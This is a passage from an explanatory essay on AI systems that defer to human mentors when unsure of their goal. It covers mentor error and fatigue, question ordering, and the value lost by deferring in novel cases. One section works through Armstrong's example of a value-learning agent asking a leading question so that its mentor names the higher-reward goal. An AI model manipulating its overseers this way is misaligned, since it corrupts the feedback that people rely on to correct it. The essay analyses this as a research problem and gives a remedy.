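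Another remedy is to check deferring like any other action. The system would compare stopping, slowing down and pulling over, and choose one that is acceptable under every hypothesis. If none is, the argument no longer guarantees safety, and the builder has to choose the option whose worst case is least harmful.

The worry grows with the number of systems. Christiano listed, among other open problems, whether all the well-behaved systems might stop at the same moment. Kosoy's answer was to start with a single AI project that works out how to organise the rest, instead of depending on trillions of robots at first.

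### Mentors who err, tire or follow a lead

One wrong answer from the mentor can permanently eliminate the intended goal. A mentor who errs on 5% of questions has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 answers.

Error rates also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In a data set of labelled photographs, nine annotators who had passed the official attention checks were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first.

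The method tracks how often the expert has recently been right, and defers only when the expert is more likely to be right than the system. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than methods that ignore time. But the rule is risky when the goal is ambiguous. A system that gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong goal would never defer to a mentor who is right 90% of the time, and would make even more decisions itself as the mentor tired. It would be safer to use the same record to decide which mentor to ask, or when to let the mentor rest.

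A builder can sometimes correct errors instead of avoiding them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Once the learner has estimated the bias, it can subtract that bias from the forecast and use the result. This works because the learner later sees the real temperature. When the learner asks a mentor what the designers want, there may be no later observation to check the answer against.

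Montreuil and colleagues also assume that getting an answer doesn't change the answer or the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather, but people are easier to influence. Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent still learning its values may manipulate the learning process, directly or indirectly.

For example, suppose the coin and the wall are equally likely to be the goal. The agent can earn 10 points if the goal is the wall, but only 4 if it is the coin, which is harder to reach. Pursuing the wrong goal earns nothing. If the agent asks the mentor a neutral question, it earns 7 points on average. If it counts whatever the mentor says as the goal, it can get 10 points by asking a leading question that always gets the answer "wall", so it has a reason to ask that question instead.

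The incentive disappears if the agent treats the answer as evidence about a goal that was already fixed. The answer to a leading question then gives it no information about that goal, so it would still have to guess, and the better guess is worth only 5 points on average. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that keep probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that no general agents of this kind are known yet. The solution also can't prevent a question from misleading somebody by accident, as the random pixels misled the user of the tank classifier.

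### Questions about differences nobody cares about

A mentor can also run out of patience before the important question comes up. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) describes a system that learns from examples of happy people and of people suffering. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and a second week asking about differences in elevation, and it asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The questions are equally good by the disagreement test because all these features varied too little in the training data to settle whether they matter.

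Suppose there are 1,000 such features and the mentor answers 20 questions a day. If the questions come in random order, the one about brains comes up after about 25 days on average. By then the mentor may be approving everything without reading it, which would violate premise 5 as well as premise 6.

Asking only when the answer would change the action removes many of these questions, but not all, because a hypothesis in which wind matters may imply a different action from the others on every windy day. Another partial remedy, from *reliable prediction*, is to draw questions from a realistic model of the questions that come up in practice. This avoids strange inputs like the random pixels, but not questions about wind, because windy days are realistic.

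Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly expected that a moderately sophisticated system could predict how a person would answer. The objection in that exchange was that a system can't rely on this knowledge while it is still learning what a "user" is and what a user wants. The proposed solution was to use what the system learns from easier lessons to guide the harder ones, while taking great care over how far to trust the earliest results.

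Using a model of people to skip questions they probably don't care about changes the guarantee, because the system then acts when hypotheses with enough weight agree, instead of only when all of them do. That is reasonable for wind, but the model might also predict that nobody cares about the coin. A compromise is to use the model only to order the questions, while still deferring on any that haven't been answered. The important questions then come early, although the total number stays the same.

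### The cost in new situations

Even if all six premises hold, the system may be least useful where people most want it to act alone. Hypotheses that fit the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones. Soares expects superintelligent systems to be valuable because they could come up with plans their builders had not thought of, and those plans are the most likely to fall in the disagreement region.

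High coverage can hide how much value is lost by deferring. Suppose 95 of 100 decisions are routine and worth 1 point each to automate, while the other five are new and worth 50 each. A system that defers on exactly those five has 95% coverage but provides only 95 of the possible 345 points, or 28%. A mentor can recover the rest only by making the new decisions as well and as quickly as the system would have. Builders also have a reason to require less agreement if competitors' systems don't defer.

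Builders can ask some of the questions before deployment by simulating unusual situations. They can't anticipate all of them, partly because deployment itself creates new ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine that the Soviets learn about the tank classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones. Each new disguise could raise questions that the army would have little time to answer.
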